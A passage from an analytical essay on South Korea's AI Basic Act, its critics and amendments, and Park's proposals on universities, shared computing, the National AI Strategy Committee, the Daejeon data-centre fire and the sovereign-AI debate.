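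The Act comes closer to meeting Park's demand for binding rules. It turns some of what companies had promised voluntarily into legal duties, and it also applies to companies based abroad. But Park's main targets are the richest AI companies in the world, and a $20,000 fine is negligible to them. The Act also does not require developers to publish the technical details that Park criticised OpenAI for withholding, although providers of high-impact systems must plan how to explain their results and give an overview of the training data.

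### Too much law or too little

Korean companies complained mainly about uncertainty and lack of time. The ministry had promised draft rules by the end of June 2025 but released them on September 8, four and a half months before the Act took effect. According to Lee, 98% of the 101 AI start-ups surveyed that December said they were not ready to comply. Start-ups have the same duties as large companies but rarely have a legal department. Some in the industry wanted a grace period of two to three years, and one lawmaker proposed postponing the law until January 2029. The newspaper Financial News welcomed the Act in *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) but still asked the government to prevent confusion among businesses.

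Others thought Korea had misjudged where other governments were heading. In March 2025 the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market institute in Seoul, published the views of Jeon Su-bong, a professor who thought governments were moving from strict rules to looser ones. Donald Trump had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek had intensified the rivalry between the United States and China. Jeon wanted the detailed rules to put industry first and to vary with the risk. Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law published a commentary titled *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*.

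The most detailed criticism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) supports the Act's national strategy and most of its help for industry, but objects to nearly every regulatory duty. ITIF argues that the Act defines an AI system so broadly that the definition could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. It also argues that watermarks are easy to remove, that labels do nothing about the harm from a fraud or a fake election video, and that computing power is a poor guide to danger. In its view, the duties for high-impact AI produce paperwork without showing whether a system works safely. In the Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암*, Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar (김 and 오마르, 2025) describe these faults as a misdiagnosis of AI's risks.

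ITIF proposes that each ministry set measurable results for AI in its own field and that the national standards institute design tests for them. The AI Safety Institute would examine systems already in use and publish its findings. ITIF does not oppose all regulation, and it wants heavier penalties for repeated or systemic breaches.

The objection to the computing threshold is strong. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the Korean threshold, and it came close to the best models of its day. Legislators like the measure because a developer knows the number before release, while nobody can test a model's effects on society in advance. It is a tolerable signal that a model needs a closer look, but it works badly as the only signal. ITIF is less convincing on labels. A label won't stop a determined propagandist, who can use a model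 from elsewhere and leave the label off, but it can help an ordinary viewer who would otherwise mistake a generated advertisement for a real one.

Civil society groups focus on the people affected when companies and officials use AI. When a program rejects a job applicant, for example, the program's user is the employer, not the applicant. The Act defines an "affected person", but its critics say it gives such people little they can enforce. Unlike the EU's rules, it also bans no use of AI outright. Korea's human rights commission warned that vague wording in the detailed rules would leave loopholes.

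Lee gives an example from the month the Act took effect, when people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act required the company to label these images or face a fine of up to 30 million won. The label did not help the people in the photographs, who had to rely on Korea's separate law against sexual deepfakes, which carries prison sentences of several years.

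Both groups of critics think the Act regulates documents more than outcomes, and they agree that "high-impact" needs a clearer definition. They disagree about how early regulation affects a country's AI industry. Industry's supporters expect it to slow Korean firms while American and Chinese rivals move ahead. The Act's supporters expect people and businesses to adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and the law's full title includes the "establishment of a foundation for trust".

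The evidence that regulation hurts firms is stronger than the evidence that it makes people trust and use AI more. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for privacy. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 47 countries found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, but this doesn't show that they would use AI products more because of a law. The European comparison is also imperfect because Korea's fines are small, which limits the damage to firms but gives the public less reason to expect compliance.

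The Act as written may burden small Korean firms more than Park's super-elite, which lends some support to the accelerationists' warning about large companies. A start-up has to pay for legal advice even if the ministry never fines it, while a large company can afford both the advice and the fine.

### The first year

There were no fines in 2026, so the year provides no evidence of whether enforcement harms companies or protects anyone. The law is also unsettled. An Se-jun (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills with conflicting aims between June 22 and August 3.

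One proposal would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would remove the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. The lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo proposed splitting that duty, so that developers would add a machine-readable mark and service companies would add a visible one. A Progressive Party bill would extend the high-impact category to systems that assign work or manage staff, which would address part of the complaint about affected people. Ahn also told The Asia Business Daily, in its *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, that the legislature should review the Act every year.

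In September, Cha Ji-ho and eleven other lawmakers introduced a separate bill that is closer to Park's concerns. It would let people demand an explanation or a review of an AI decision and guarantee them access to public AI services without discrimination. Kim Mi-jeong reported for ZDNet Korea that the bill's sponsors want to add citizens' rights to a law focused on industry, technology and safety.

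The government has begun its own revision. ZDNet Korea reported that a study group moved on to drafting clauses in September and is also considering AI agents and robots. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that in November the Strategy Committee adopted a framework, centred on the Basic Act, for ministries to follow when writing AI laws. The Electronic Times reported that the committee's vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, said at its November 6 meeting that this would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

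Jeon Chang-bae, who heads the International Association for AI and Ethics, told the online newspaper Pressian on December 4, 2026 that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does, and called for a central body responsible for safety. The comparison with China is easier to defend, since Chinese providers need official approval before they offer many generative services to the public. The United States has no general federal AI law, but California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for a single violation. In Korea, the ministry can start imposing its much smaller fines in January 2027, unless it extends the grace period.

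## What Park wants the Korean state to build

Besides rules to restrain AI companies, a country needs researchers, computers and ministries that know how to use them. Park discusses these needs in the sixth lecture of *AI Lecture 2025*. One heading, probably about a society that does not define things, seems to refer back to his complaint that Korean governments act before working out what they are trying to do. The lecture ends with a list of what the government should and should not do. The publisher's extracts include his reasoning about universities but not that list, so his priorities are clearer than the specific measures he proposes.

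### Universities

In the passage at Librairie Coréenne, Park writes that world-class universities and research institutes made the United States, Germany and Britain advanced countries and let them attract talent from around the world. A country that is catching up can send its best students to those institutions, since it mostly needs engineers who can apply what others have discovered. A leading country needs people who make the discoveries, so Park worries about the state of Korea's basic science departments.

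The book came out after the government had cut its 2024 research budget from 31.1 trillion won to 26.5 trillion. But Korea still spends about 5% of its GDP on research and development, including company spending, one of the highest shares in the world. That level of spending fits Park's argument about attitude better than it would fit a call for more money.

Several of the engineers who built Korea's memory-chip industry trained in America and came home, so studying abroad is not a loss in itself. The balance of arrivals and departures is a better measure of loss. According to Stanford University's AI Index, Korea lost a net 0.36 AI specialists for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024. Evidence from China also gives Park some support. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never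 studied or worked outside China.

Park's warning that Korea could become a developing country again goes too far. Very few countries have reached Korea's level of income and then fallen back, and the damage from weak physics departments would be gradual. Slower growth and dependence on other countries' technology are more likely, and both would still be serious.

### Shared computers

The lecture also covers the National AI Research Resource, an American plan for sharing research computers. Park's figure of 16,000 top-end chips for Llama 3.1 shows why researchers would need to share. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $400 million, more than any university department could spend. If only companies can run experiments at this scale, outside researchers cannot check the companies' claims about their models.

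Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and in January 2023 the resulting task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later. Researchers submit project proposals, and those selected receive time on government supercomputers or commercial clouds, along with data and models.

This would be a sensible but limited answer to the concentration of power that Park describes. A shared facility lets academics study large models and train modest ones, but not compete with companies like Meta, which now spends more than $2.6 billion on buildings and equipment in a typical month. The pilot also relied on gifts from the industry it was meant to counterbalance. Nvidia contributed $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits.

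In October 2025 Nvidia announced a larger deal to supply Korea with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. Park may have commented on this purchase, but his position is not established. By the standard of the American plan, the total number of chips would matter less than how many a university laboratory could book.

### What Canada does

Park's heading on Canada does not identify a policy. He may mean the research funding Canada has given its AI institutes since 2017, or its rules for automated government decisions, which would fit his interest in procedure.

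Since April 2020, a Canadian federal department that wants to use software to make or support a decision about a person has had to first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials answer about a hundred questions on the decision, the data and the people affected. Their answers are converted into a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions may take 15% off that score. The final score determines which of four levels the system falls into, with each level covering a quarter of the scale. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department has to publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge the decision.

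This is stricter than the rights assessment in Korea's AI Basic Act, which is only a duty to make an effort. But it binds only the government, and departments have been slow to comply. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University counted 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, while departments had published fewer than thirty assessments. Some of those tools fall outside the rules, but it is unlikely that nine in ten do.

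### The National AI Strategy Committee

The National AI Strategy Committee, which now decides most of these questions in Korea, did not exist when Park wrote. A presidential decree of September 4, 2025 created it from an older council. Shin & Kim explain that the decree added the power to coordinate ministries' AI projects and check their results, and raised the membership from 45 to 50. President Lee Jae-myung chairs the committee. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*, it started with eight subcommittees and a proposed government AI budget of 10.1 trillion won for 2026 to oversee.

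Park would have been a natural recruit for the committee, since he headed a project at the think tank of Lee's party, but it is unconfirmed whether he joined or in what role. The Asia Business Daily counted 33 private-sector members and 52 further subcommittee members without listing them. A year later, Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* reported that ten division chairs attended the anniversary meeting, but did not name them. It is also unconfirmed whether Park has a role in the second term, which began under a new full-time vice chair, Ha Jung-woo. The committee's work, good or bad, should therefore not be attributed to him.

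The committee's main product so far is the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. It has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations in twelve areas, including computing, talent, AI models and public-sector AX. AX, or "AI transformation", is the Korean policy term for rebuilding an industry or public administration around AI. Park's lecture covers many of the same topics, but almost any national AI plan written that year would too, so the overlap is not evidence of influence.

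The committee's subcommittees and task forces held about a hundred meetings in three months, including one overnight debate, and had a draft of the plan by November 2025. Germany took nineteen months over the exercise Park admires. The Korean committee started from a goal already chosen, to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. With a green paper, it would have asked the public what that goal meant and whether it was the right one. Citizens can at least judge what Ha has promised for the committee's second term. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*, quotes Ha as saying it would bring changes people can feel, in areas such as civil petitions and national taxes.

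### The fire in Daejeon

The committee's most detailed work on public administration began after a fire at a government data center. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for the central government, were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room when one caught fire. All 709 government systems in the building went down, and the last came back after 95 days. Two days after the fire began, the president told the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems.

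According to the committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향* (2026), the centre had a separate battery room in the basement when it opened in 2005, but after 2012 it put batteries in the server rooms. A fire at a private data centre in October 2022 alerted staff to the danger. They began moving the batteries in 2024 and were still moving them when the centre itself caught fire.

Responsibility was also split between the Service, which ran the machines, and the ministries, which each ran their own software. In March 2024 one agency asked for a recovery system for its most critical service. The Service refused in April because it had not yet settled its policy on such systems. The refusal is a clear example of what Park has complained about for years, a state that does not define its problems.

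The committee started by defining its terms. Its report distinguishes a backup, which is a copy of data, from a recovery system, which can take over the service. It then sorts government systems by how much harm an interruption would do.

| Grade | Example | Target for restoring service | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | Within an hour | Two centres run the system at the same time |
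| A2 | Disease-control information | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system takes over |
| A3 | Official documents, budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | Staff restore the system elsewhere from a continuous copy of the data |
| A4 | Agency home pages, staff messaging | None set | A backup kept at another site |

Sorting the systems saves a lot of money. In 2026 the government budgeted 212 billion won to give 13 systems a second live centre, or about 16 billion won each. Copying the data of another 121 systems cost 94 billion won, less than 0.8 billion each. Nine in ten of the 8,207 systems that the committee wants to protect between 2027 and 2030 need only the off-site backup.

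Park might have liked the rest of the plan less. The committee wants to close the Daejeon centre by 2030, keep classified data in government-controlled centres and move sensitive and open data to private clouds. At least five of the seven industry members on the task force behind the plan came from companies that sell cloud services, including Naver, KT and NHN. The task force's member list includes neither Park nor any group representing the public.

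There were good reasons to choose those members. The Service had about 300 officials and depended on roughly a thousand contract staff, and a former employee told the task force that it could not attract strong candidates on civil-service pay. The people who know how to keep a large data centre running work for cloud companies. But their recommendations would also create a market for their employers, and a state that worries about a few firms controlling AI should want at least one member with no commercial interest in the outcome.

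The report also bears on whether a critic can judge a government programme from inside it. Its record of meetings includes disagreements. One member argued that the interior ministry's recovery targets of 12 hours and five days were too slow for cloud systems, yet impossible for old servers that the state would have to replace through normal purchasing. The committee identifies this person only as "member F", so the public cannot tell who objected and who went along. An insider can still learn about a refused request that no outside columnist would hear of, and may get a target changed.

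That would hurt Park, whose influence comes from saying things under his own name. If he does advise the government, he could limit the harm by declaring the role whenever he writes about AI policy and publishing his dissents. He already checks his old forecasts in print, which is a good sign. There is no known public challenge to Park on this point, or answer from him.

### Build models or use them

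The plan's spending raises the question of sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing capacity that a country controls itself. At a forum of the Korean Academy of Science and Technology in April 2025, Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor of computer science at KAIST, argued against making sovereign AI the priority. In his view, Korea gains more from using AI well than from building its own models.

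The case is strong because a hospital or shipyard benefits when AI improves its work, whoever trained the model. A Korean firm can also run the free foreign models on its own machines without sending data overseas. Money spent on catching up with those models can't be spent on training nurses and welders to use them. Park might recognise the objection, since he wants Korea to give up its habit of copying what leading countries have already built.

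Supporters of domestic models reply that foreign companies can withdraw their models or raise prices, and that foreign governments can forbid exports. They add that building models trains people who understand them, and that a country without such people will struggle even to choose well among foreign products. Park's book gives support to both sides, because he fears monopoly, which favours a domestic alternative, but also admires open-source software, which favours adapting what already exists. His position on the government's model programme is unclear.

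Under that programme, the government chose five teams in 2025 to develop an "independent" foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because its model used a ready-made image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Engineers routinely reuse such components. The teams might have spent their money differently if everyone had agreed beforehand how much of a model had to be Korean.

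The programme has already produced something useful to both camps. Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) describes 29 sets of training data that the five teams built with 15 billion won of public money. The government opened them to everyone in August 2026. They contain about 1.56 trillion tokens, or chunks of text, in theory enough to train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters, which is in line with a common rule of about twenty tokens per parameter. Meta used ten times as much for Llama 3.1, so the data alone will not produce a leading model. But people who only want to adapt a foreign model to Korean can use it too, and it remains available even though two of the five teams lost their places in the first round.

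The government could test the two positions fairly cheaply by giving the same petitions and tax questions to the best Korean model and the best free foreign one, both running on servers in Korea, and publishing the error rates and costs. The builders would have a good argument if agencies and companies chose Korean models without a subsidy or an order to do so. Their case would also be stronger if foreign suppliers cut off access or stopped giving models away. Kim's side would be right if the Korean models stayed behind free ones year after year while firms using foreign models became more productive. Useful measures of Park's own proposals are how many university researchers get time on the state's new chips and how many of the doctoral students who leave come back.
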